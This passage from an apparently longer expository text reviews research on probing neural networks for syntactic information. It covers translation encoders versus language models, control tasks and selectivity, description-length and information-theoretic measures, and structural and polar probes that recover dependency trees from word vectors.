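| Great-grandparent | 45.1% | 43.6% | 56.3% | 59.1% | 63.0% | 67.5% |

Part of speech is predicted most accurately from layer 1, the parent constituent from layer 3, and the two larger constituents from layer 4. Accuracy barely differs between layers for the parent, but each additional layer adds several points for the great-grandparent. Blevins and colleagues found the same pattern, with deeper layers better at predicting constituents higher in the tree, in networks for language modelling, parsing and identifying who did what to whom. They suggest that each layer may build larger units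 out of the smaller ones in the layer below.

Their other experiment fits this explanation less well. A probe received the vectors of two words and had to decide whether a dependency linked them, where chance accuracy was 50%. For the translation encoder, accuracy rose from 61% with the embeddings to 73% at layer 1, then fell to 63% in all higher layers. Part of the layer pattern may also not come from training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that even in untrained recurrent networks, the first layer was better for parts of speech and the second preserved more information about distant words. Larger constituents depend on more distant words, so a higher layer has an advantage with them even before training.

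### The same syntax for different target languages

French, Chinese and Arabic differ greatly in grammar, so an English encoder might learn a different analysis of English for each target language. In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues found that an Arabic encoder represented Arabic word structure best when it translated into English, less well for German, and worst for Hebrew, although Hebrew is the most similar to Arabic. In the 2018 study, the effect of the target language shrank from one to two percentage points after training on 200,000 sentences to about half a point after two million, except for Chinese.

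Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, asked whether this also holds for larger structures. They trained separate networks to translate English into Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and a sixth to copy the English. The training data was about 11 million sentences from the United Nations. They probed the top layer of each four-layer encoder for the same labels that Blevins and colleagues used, training 20 probes for each combination of target language and label to average out random variation.

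All five translation encoders beat the per-word baseline for the parent, grandparent and great-grandparent constituents, while the copier did not do so consistently. The five differed by less than two percentage points on each of these tasks, although their translation quality ranged from 25 BLEU points for Chinese to 56 for Spanish. Chang and Rafferty also calculated a separate score for every label, such as noun phrase or question, and correlated the scores across target languages. The correlations were above 0.98 for parents and above 0.99 for the two higher levels. Label frequency doesn't fully explain this similarity, because all five encoders scored about the same on noun phrases, which made up 25% of the grandparents, as on question clauses, which made up 0.6%.

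On parts of speech, however, every encoder scored slightly below the baseline. Chang and Rafferty suggest that these labels may be less useful for translation than other information. Another likely reason is that their encoders read only from left to right, so the vector for a word contains nothing about what follows. Blevins and colleagues' encoder read in both directions and beat its baseline by almost five points, and Belinkov and colleagues also got better part-of-speech results from two-way encoders.

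The same limitation affects the constituents. In *The mouse moves*, the constituent above *the mouse* is the whole sentence, but in *The mouse by the cat moves* it is a longer noun phrase. A left-to-right encoder that has reached *mouse* does not have enough information to determine which tree is correct.

To find out what the encoders missed, Chang and Rafferty compared the 50 written sentences that had the highest great-grandparent accuracy with the 50 that had the lowest.

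| Feature, after Chang and Rafferty | Best 50 sentences | Worst 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 31% |
| Average length in words | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| Infinitive phrases | 26 | 5 |
| Sentences with negation | 13 | 4 |
| Sentences with an omitted "to be" or an appositive | 0 | 16 |
| Embedded clauses after the word that introduces them | 9 | 5 |
| Embedded clauses before that word | 0 | 10 |

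Many of the difficult sentences leave out a word that would signal their structure. *He pronounced the homework finished* lacks the *was* of *the homework was finished*, and an appositive such as *Grant, the star baker* lacks *who is*. Infinitives and negated clauses, which are marked by *to* and *not*, were much more common among the easy sentences. Chang and Rafferty conclude that the encoders depend on explicit cues.

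Omitting *that* did much less harm. Of the nine embedded clauses in the best sentences, six had no *that*, as in *The dog wished he was taller*. Five of these six followed a verb that usually introduces a clause, so the verb was a cue. The worst sentences were also more than twice as long as the best, and longer sentences can contain more appositives and omissions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of missing cues, although length alone would not explain why the shorter sentences had five times as many infinitives.

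Chang and Rafferty also compared the encoders with two models they trained directly on grammatical annotation. One, a recurrent network of the same design, learned the constituent labels from about 160,000 words of text. It performed worse than the probes on the translation encoders at all three constituent levels, probably because the encoders had already learned from millions of sentences, but its accuracy on individual sentences correlated closely with theirs (*r* = 0.84). The other model, a parser with an explicit grammar of probabilistic phrase-building rules, was 7 to 9 points less accurate than the translation encoders overall, but 9 points more accurate on their 50 worst sentences. The encoders' errors on those sentences may therefore have more to do with recurrent networks than with translation as a task.

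### Why translation teaches more than copying

A network that copies sentences only needs to preserve the words and their order. It has to reproduce the same word, *chased*, in both *The cat chased the mouse* and *The mouse was chased by the cat*. A network that translates into French has to write *a poursuivi* in the active sentence and *a été poursuivie* in the passive one, where the final *e* agrees with the feminine subject *la souris*. To choose the right form, it must represent the voice of the English sentence and the subject of the verb. Differences in word order create similar demands, because the decoder needs information about which words belong together before it can move them.

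Better performance at the training task therefore does not guarantee more grammatical information in the vectors. The English copier in the 2018 study by Belinkov and colleagues copied almost perfectly, scoring 96.6 BLEU, but a probe on its top layer reached only 86.9% part-of-speech accuracy. That was slightly worse than a probe on the copier's own word embeddings, and the translation encoders reached 90.5% to 92.5%.

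### Translation and language modelling compared

The early studies did not establish whether networks learn more grammar from translation or from language modelling. Blevins and colleagues, for example, had trained their translation network and their language model on different data. Zhang and Bowman used the same source of text and similar recurrent networks for every task. Their main test was predicting supertags, which describe how a word combines with others. A verb like *chases* has the supertag *(S\NP)/NP*, which means that it forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its right and another on its left. The data contain 1,327 supertags, and the correct sequence of them nearly determines the parse.

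The table gives the best layer of each network after training on five million sentences. In the last column, the probe learned from only 1% of the labelled sentences.

| Training task, after Zhang and Bowman | All labelled sentences | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling in both directions | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| Translation | 92.2% | 81.2% |
| Predicting the next sentence | 88.6% | 75.1% |
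| No training (random weights) | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Language modelling from left to right | 84.0% | 74.3% |
| Copying | 83.7% | 68.7% |
| Per-word baseline | 71.6% | 62.3% |

Language modelling beats translation by only 0.4 points with all the labels, and only when the probe receives vectors from both a forward and a backward model. A left-to-right model alone does far worse, as expected, because the test often depends on the words that follow. Zhang and Bowman point out that language models, like the probes, receive a training signal at every word, which may favour the language models here. More important in practice, a two-way language model trained on one million sentences already did slightly better than a translation model trained on five million, and raw text is much easier to obtain than translated text.

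The untrained network's 85.4% suggests that all these scores may partly reflect what the probe memorises. With many labelled examples, a probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag, and random weights preserve enough information about neighbouring words for that. In a separate test, the untrained networks were better than all the trained ones for identifying nearby words. With 1% of the labels, memorising no longer works. The translation network then leads the untrained one by 19 points instead of 7, and even the network trained to copy its input does better than the untrained one.

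### Transformer translation models

Several of these findings carried over when translation moved to transformers. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) extracted dependency relations from the encoder's attention weights and found that specific attention heads marked them. The lower layers tended to contain more syntax and the higher ones more semantics. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) found a somewhat different division in recurrent networks, with parts of speech in the lower layers and both long-distance syntactic relations and meaning in the higher ones. Whether syntax appears in the lower or higher layers depends partly on which kind of syntax the probe tests.

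In Blevins and colleagues' language model, constituent labels became less readable near the top, whereas in the translation encoder accuracy held steady or kept rising. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) offers an explanation. Voita and colleagues trained the same transformer design on the same English text for translation, language modelling and masked language modelling, then estimated how much information the vector at each layer retained about the word at its position. In the left-to-right language model, this information declined sharply towards the top, while information about the next word increased. The translation encoder lost much less. Because it prepares vectors for the decoder and predicts no words itself, its upper layers don't need to replace the analysis of the sentence with a prediction.

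As well as analysing the source language, the encoder carries information about the target language. According to *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (2020), the trained decoder's output classifier can predict target-language words from an English–German encoder. Its accuracy was already unexpectedly high at the embeddings and improved with each layer.

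A later comparison favours translation over language modelling. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, trained five transformers on matched data in six languages. Two were encoder-decoder models, one trained to translate and the other to restore corrupted text, a task closer to copying. Probes for English parts of speech scored 92.2% on the translation encoder and 78.9% on the restoring one, and the translation encoder also scored higher in the other five languages. A left-to-right language model reached 69.1% and a masked language model 37.9%.

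The last two figures are hard to compare with the others, because the two language models have no separate encoder and Li and colleagues probed their final layer. Voita and colleagues found that in a left-to-right model, the vector at that layer holds less information about the current word than it does in earlier layers. When Li and colleagues allowed all the weights to change during training on the labels, the masked model's score rose to 96.0%, the same as the translation model's. They trained each network only once and call the evidence tentative.

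Experiments that supply explicit syntax also suggest that ordinary translation networks miss some useful structure. In 2017, Li, Xiong and colleagues, in *Modeling Source Syntax for Neural Machine Translation*, gave recurrent encoders labels from the source sentence's parse tree and obtained better translations. The labels should have added little if the encoders had already extracted everything useful about the structure. *Top-down string-to-dependency Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies the idea to the output side, describing a recurrent decoder that generates a dependency tree together with the words of the translation and uses a stack of pending actions to track the unfinished parts.

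Recent probing studies have focused on language models. *Derivational Probing* (2025) continues the work on layers by tracing how small pieces of a dependency tree form and join into the whole tree across layers. Graichen and colleagues examined 147 probing studies of transformer language models and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information.

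## What a successful readout does and does not show

A probe can predict grammatical labels accurately for several reasons. The network's vectors may be arranged in a regular way that reflects the grammar. But the probe may also have learned the task from its own training examples, using the vectors only to tell words apart. Knowing the word is often enough to predict its label, as the per-word baselines showed. Even if the vectors reflect the grammar, the rest of the network may not use that information, like the invented output layer that did not use the subject's number. Better probing methods can address the role of the probe and of word identity, but they cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

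### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second task without linguistic content. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary and used that label for every occurrence of the word.

| Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | verb |
| mouse | noun | preposition |
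| by | preposition | noun |
| the | determiner | verb |
| cat | noun | determiner |
| moves | verb | noun |

The control label of *mouse* gives no clue to the label of *cat*. To get both right, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the label that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

*selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task*

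Suppose two probes both assign the correct part of speech to all six words. If the first also gets all six control labels right, its selectivity is 100% − 100% = 0, and memorisation could explain its success. If the second gets the control label right only for the two occurrences of *the*, its selectivity is 100% − 33% = 67 points, so it probably relied on something the vectors of different nouns have in common.

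Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, a two-layer recurrent language model that reads text in both directions. The results for its first layer were as follows:

| Probe, after Hewitt and Liang | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

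The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest is far better at memorising random labels. Dropout, a popular way to limit such probes by disabling random units during training, did not reliably make them more selective.

Choosing a probe was harder when the task was to find each word's head in the dependency tree. The control task picked a rule at random for each word, attaching every occurrence of it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe, which compares two vectors through a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real heads. Hewitt and Liang therefore accept that a less selective probe may sometimes be preferable, because a simple probe may be unable to extract some information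 about trees.

Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess its part of speech. The same effect could partly explain why probes predict parts of speech better from the lower layers of translation encoders.

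The control score depends on the network and layer being probed as well as on the probe. The same linear probe got 71% of the control labels right on ELMo's first layer, 65% on its second, and 76% on an untrained network (calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this problem for a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. The method scored 74% on random labels, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

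High selectivity also doesn't show that the probe uses context. Word embeddings already tend to place nouns near other nouns, so a linear probe could be accurate and selective without any information about the sentence. For that reason, the per-word baseline is still necessary, and researchers have also tried probes for tree structure on sentences made of nonsense words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. The random labels have to be assigned so that a probe could predict them using the shortcut the experimenter suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it recover the right answer. A probe could have done well by detecting a state's position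 in the reasoning, so one control gave all states at the same position a single random label. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this second control.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another approach is to keep the real labels and train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as Zhang and Bowman did for supertags. They found the same pattern for parts of speech, where the untrained network came within three percentage points of the best language model when the probe was trained on all the labelled data.

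A recurrent network with random weights still preserves information about the words it has read. Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network untrained and train only the classifier that reads its states. A probe's score on an untrained network therefore shows how much of its score on a trained one comes from the network's design and input.

Hewitt and Liang's results show why it helps to combine this baseline with a control task. An untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, almost the same as ELMo's second layer at 96.6%. But selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer. The similar accuracies therefore probably have different causes, and they don't establish that training taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech.

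*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison a formal statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to human emotions. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple probe on BERT with random weights predicted with some success whether film reviews were positive or negative. It proposes accepting a result only if it clearly exceeds those from the same analysis of randomised networks. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller. The paper calls the test a low bar because a trained network can pass even when the probe doesn't measure what the researcher claims. For example, a researcher may take the fact that a property is readable as evidence that the network computes with it.

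### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Zhang and Bowman distinguished trained from untrained networks by reducing the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang detected memorisation by reducing the probe's size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined both ideas in one measure. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label.

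If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, that label costs one bit, and at a probability of 1/16 it costs four. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total is

*description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)*

where *xᵢ* is a vector and *yᵢ* its label. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels may predict them well, but it needs many precise weights and is expensive to send.

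Voita and Titov calculated the total in two ways. In the variational code, the sender transmits the weights only as precisely as necessary, and training removes units whose weights would take more bits to send than they save on the labels. In the online code, the sender transmits only the labels, not the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, using log₂ *K* bits for each label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on these labels, use the probes to encode the next portion, and repeat this with more and more data until all the labels have been sent. Poor predictions in the early rounds add many bits, so the total is small if the probe can learn the task from few examples.

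The online code gave these results for ELMo, in thousands of bits for about 950,000 labelled words:

| Vectors, after Voita and Titov | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Bits, part of speech | Bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real part-of-speech labels, but the random labels took about 75% more bits to describe because they needed a larger probe. Under the variational code, both probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and training cut these to 33 and 49 units for the real labels but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels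 in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. The probe received two linked words and had to name the dependency between them, such as subject. Accuracy differed only slightly, at 94.0% with ELMo's first layer and 90.3% with the random one, but encoding the labels took 74,000 bits with ELMo's layer and 106,000 with the random one.

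The same labels took 175,000 bits with the word embeddings alone. Random layers therefore achieved about two thirds of the total saving by mixing information about other words into each vector. Training accounts for the remaining third, which is a clear effect of learning but much smaller than the full difference between the embeddings and the trained layer.

### Can a representation contain more syntax than the sentence?

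Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a representation *R* contains about a label *T*, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)*

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. The difference, *H(T)* − *H(T | R)*, is the information the vector carries about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this difference, because its mistakes can only make the remaining uncertainty look larger. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however large the probe is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false choice when they ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

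But then the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. A network computes its vectors from the sentence *S* alone, and processing data cannot add information about the label, so

*I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)*

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain the same information as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because continuous vectors are extremely unlikely to be exactly identical. They conclude that a perfect probe would give insight into the language but not into the representation.

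The argument is sound, and it rules out describing probing results as differences in mutual information. An encrypted text contains all the syntactic information in the original, since anyone with the key can restore it, but encrypting a text doesn't analyze its grammar. Likewise, a sentence's word embeddings in order, the states of an untrained network and the top layer of BERT normally all contain the same information about its syntax. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish the representations that probing studies set out to compare.

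Pimentel and colleagues accept that the results can also be interpreted as showing that networks like BERT make syntactic information easier to extract. Their own experiments support this. They trained large probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vectors also identify the word. Yet for parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages and slightly lower in the other six. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, so even their most powerful probes measured what was practical to extract.

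On dependency labels, BERT did better than fastText in every language. The largest gain, in English, was 12% of the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits. This percentage understates how much context matters, because fastText already removes most of the uncertainty. FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, leaves 1.00 bit and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves.

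Pimentel and colleagues also doubt that a good probe should be bad at memorising. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, but they point out that people who know a language have also memorised a great deal, such as its words. This is a reasonable objection to selectivity as a general standard for probes, but researchers still need to check whether a particular score comes from a lookup table.

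In 2020 they knew of hardly any attempts to define ease of extraction rigorously, and recommended that researchers work on it. Description length is one candidate, because it includes both the complexity of the rule and the examples needed to learn it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) takes a related approach, measuring information from the standpoint of an observer with limited data. Processing a sentence can make more information available to such an observer, so the inequality above no longer holds.

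Ease of extraction also matters for the network, because each later layer can perform only a limited computation on the vectors it receives. If a linear map can extract whether the subject is singular or plural, the next layer can do so in one step. But ease of extraction always depends on the kind of probe and the amount of labelled data, so a difference between layers found with one probe may not hold for another.

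### Predicting the vectors from the grammar

A probe's accuracy also doesn't indicate how much of a representation is devoted to a property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, turned the procedure around. Their encoding probe takes linguistic features of a word as input and predicts the network's vector with a linear regression. They measure the share of variation in the vectors that the regression fails to explain, then remove one group of features and fit it again:

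*contribution of syntax = unexplained share without syntax − unexplained share with all features*

If, for example, all the features together leave 50% of the variation unexplained and removing the syntactic features raises this to 53%, syntax contributes three percentage points. Variation that either syntax or vocabulary could explain counts towards neither, because the regression can still predict it without one of them. Therefore, if parts of speech were readable only because the vectors identify the words, removing the syntactic features would make no difference.

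Shen and colleagues used text from audiobooks and represented vocabulary with a 100-number fastText vector for each word. The syntactic features included the word's part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree. Removing the syntactic features made the predictions worse for BERT and for two versions of a speech model, so the readable syntax is not just a by-product of vocabulary. Removing the vocabulary features worsened the predictions more in all three models. Both sets of features contributed more in BERT than in the speech models. Shen and colleagues report the contributions layer by layer and give no single figure for the share due to syntax.

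Vocabulary's lead over syntax depends partly on how many numbers describe each. When Shen and colleagues compressed the vocabulary vectors from 100 numbers to 25 for one speech model, the vectors' contribution fell to 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. The syntactic features also included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, which a network can track without grammatical analysis. Some of the contribution credited to syntax may therefore come from position and length alone.

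The new method and an ordinary probe can give very different results. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, a probe could still recognise speech sounds well above the baseline, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the vectors. Even when a property explains much of the variation, that doesn't show that the network uses it. If the number *s* in the invented network were 100 times larger, it would account for nearly all the variation in the hidden state, but the output layer would still not use it. Shen and colleagues note that their method, like ordinary probing, is observational.

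### How far the published evidence reaches

Most research on syntax in transformers has the same limitation, as 81% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed were purely observational. They also warn that publication bias may have inflated the 85% success rate of the 147 probing studies. The rate is based on the results each study reported, regardless of which baselines it used.

Most of the evidence comes from English and from BERT and its variants. English was the only language tested in 69% of the articles, and 91% included it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% together with its variants. The review covers work up to July 2025 but leaves out recurrent networks and translation models, so its figures don't cover the earlier encoder studies. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, a drop that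 Graichen and colleagues link to growing awareness of the method's limits.

They also compared probing with tests of models' behavior. Models handle some grammatical phenomena, such as agreement, much better than others, such as negation, but probes succeeded at about the same rate for all of them. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to how well a model has mastered a construction. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise found that probe scores do not explain models' performance on grammatical tests.

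## Parse trees as distances and directions between word vectors

The probes described so far predict one label at a time, such as a word's part of speech or its parent constituent. A high score shows that the labels are easy to extract, but not that the vectors are arranged like a tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested for this arrangement by looking for a part of the vector space in which words lie close together when they are close in the dependency tree.

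### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. Two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1, so the distances between all pairs of words determine the tree except for the direction of its links. A network whose word vectors had matching distances would therefore represent the whole tree apart from those directions.

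Its complete vectors are unlikely to match, because they also carry information about meaning and much else. The structural probe therefore applies a linear map *B*, the same for all sentences, which can discard whatever is irrelevant to the tree. After the map, the squared distance between words *i* and *j* is

*d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²*

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, with *mouse* at (1, 0, 0), *cat* at (1, 1, 3) and *moves* at (0, 0, 3). The squared distance between *cat* and *moves* is 2, and the other two squared distances are both 10, so *cat* seems to belong with *moves*. If *B* drops the third number, the squared distances become 1 between *mouse* and *moves*, 1 between *mouse* and *cat*, and 2 between *cat* and *moves*, which are the distances between these words in the parse tree of *The mouse by the cat moves*.

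Training leaves the network frozen and adjusts *B* to minimise the gap between the two kinds of distance:

*loss = Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ |tree distance(i, j) − d(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|*

The outer sum is over the training sentences, and the inner sum is over all pairs of words in a sentence. Dividing by |*s*|², the squared sentence length, stops long sentences from dominating the total. Hewitt and Manning used hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

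For a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words and then builds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of links in the correct parse that this tree also contains, ignoring their direction and label. Hewitt and Manning also report the rank correlation between the predicted distances and the distances in the correct parse, where 1 means that both put the word pairs in the same order.

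| Vectors, after Hewitt and Manning | Attachment score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word embeddings | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

Linking each word to its neighbour gets almost half the links right, so a score of 50% would mean little. BERT-large scores 23 points above the best baseline, the random recurrent layer. The poor result for word embeddings also eases the worry behind selectivity, because it shows that the probe can't build trees just by learning which words tend to go together.

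A second linear map recovers depth, the number of links between a word and the root, from the squared length of the word's transformed vector. Depth gives each link its direction, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. On BERT-large, this probe found the root up to 90.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the random recurrent layer.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. They were testing the narrower hypothesis that a single distance measure for the whole space gives the right distance between every pair of words.

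### Why squared distance suits trees

The squaring began as a practical choice. Hewitt and Manning found that it worked better than ordinary distance and left the reason open. It is easiest to see with three words of *The mouse by the cat moves*. Put *moves* at the origin, *mouse* one unit away in direction *e₁*, and *cat* one unit further in a perpendicular direction *e₂*:

*moves = (0, 0), mouse = (1, 0), cat = (1, 1)*

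The squared distances are 1 from *moves* to *mouse*, 1 from *mouse* to *cat*, and 1² + 1² = 2 from *moves* to *cat*. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up, just as the links on a path do.

Ordinary distance could also represent these three words, by placing them on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2, but it fails once the tree branches. In the full sentence, *mouse* is also linked to *the*, so *moves*, *cat* and *the* should each be 1 from *mouse* and 2 from one another. For *moves* and *cat* to be 2 apart, *mouse* has to be exactly halfway between them. It also has to be halfway between *moves* and *the*, which puts *cat* and *the* at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. With squared distances, *the* can be placed at *e₁ + e₃*, using a third perpendicular direction.

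In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues proved that the words of every tree can be arranged so that the squared distance between any two equals the number of links between them. They place the root at the origin and every other word one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. Two words *m* links apart are then separated by *m* perpendicular unit steps, so their squared distance is *m*. If the distance is raised to any power lower than two, some trees have no exact arrangement.

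A sentence of *n* words needs *n* − 1 perpendicular directions, so a 50-word sentence needs 49. This fits well with Hewitt and Manning's finding that the probe stopped improving once *B* had 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a network could produce approximately the right distances by placing each word a random step away from its head.

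The proof shows that vectors can represent a tree exactly, with a squared distance of 1 between each pair of linked words. In BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared distance varied with the type of dependency, from about 1.2 for some types, such as compounds, to about 2.5 for others, such as passive auxiliaries. They suggest that these systematic differences may carry information that a dependency tree lacks.

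Departures from the exact arrangement can also change the recovered tree. Suppose *cat* moves from (1, 1) to (0.3, 0.8), while the other two words stay where they are:

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance with *cat* at (1, 1) | Squared distance with *cat* at (0.3, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mouse, cat | 1 | 1 | 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13 |
| cat, moves | 2 | 2 | 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73 |

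The spanning tree now starts with the shortest link, from *cat* to *moves*, and then adds the link from *mouse* to *moves*. These two links connect all three words, so the tree leaves out the correct link from *mouse* to *cat*. The verb is now linked to both nouns, as if the cat were moving too, and the attachment score for these three words drops from 100% to 50%. This happens even though the distance from *mouse* to *cat* is still nearly right, because the tree depends on which distances are smallest.

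### The polar probe

Even a perfect structural probe cannot show who is chasing whom in *The cat chases the mouse*, because *The mouse chases the cat* has the same tree distances. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* proposes that the direction from one word to another carries this information. If *chases* is at the origin, with subjects in direction *e₁* from their verb and objects in direction *e₂*, then *cat* is at (1, 0) and *mouse* is at (0, 1) in the first sentence, and their positions are swapped in the second.

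The polar probe also uses a single linear map. For two linked words it takes the difference between their vectors, *s = hᵢ − hⱼ*, and during training it compares these differences across many links:

*angular loss = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1[same type])²*

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The term 1[same type] is 1 if both links have the same label, such as subject, and 0 otherwise. This is a contrastive loss, so minimising it aligns links of the same type and moves links of different types towards right angles. The polar probe minimises the structural probe's loss plus ten times the angular loss.

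To label a new link, the probe compares it with the average direction of each type. A link of (0.9, 0.3) has a cosine of 0.95 with the subject direction *e₁* and 0.32 with the object direction *e₂*, so it counts as a subject link. Reversing the two words gives (−0.9, −0.3), which has a cosine of −0.95 with *e₁*. The size of the cosine determines the link's type, and its sign determines which word is the head.

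The two parts of the loss can't both reach zero in most sentences, because exact tree distances require all links to be perpendicular to each other, while the angular loss requires links of the same type to be parallel. For example, *The mouse by the cat moves* has two determiner links. If both point in direction *e₃*, the first *the* is at *e₁ + e₃* and the second at *e₁ + e₂ + e₃*. Their squared distance is 1, although three links separate them in the tree. A trained probe can only approximate both conditions, for instance by giving links of the same type a shared component and letting them differ otherwise. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, since the polar probe recovered unlabelled links about as well as the structural probe did.

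The paper measured how well the directions distinguish types of link using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types. Chance is therefore 50%. The polar probe averaged 95% and the structural probe 74%. The network's hidden states reached 80% without any probe, so training the structural probe on distances alone had removed some of the information about type. On a network with random weights, the polar probe stayed at 50%.

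As the paper suggests, the 80% is probably due to word classes. Nouns lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, so the difference between a noun and a verb already tends to have a typical direction. An untrained network lacks this clustering, so it is a weak baseline for the claim that the directions represent syntax. A stronger baseline would be a polar probe on a trained network's word embeddings, which keep the word classes but have no context, but the paper doesn't include one.

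The labelled attachment score is a stricter test, because a link counts only if the probe finds the right pair of words, the right head and the right label. In all three of the main models, the best layer was the sixteenth:

| Model | Labelled attachment score at layer 16 |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | 70.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6% |

On Llama-2-7B, this was nearly twice the structural probe's score. The newer probe still gets three or four links in ten wrong. BERT-large is by far the smallest of the three models but does best, probably because it uses the context on both sides of each word.

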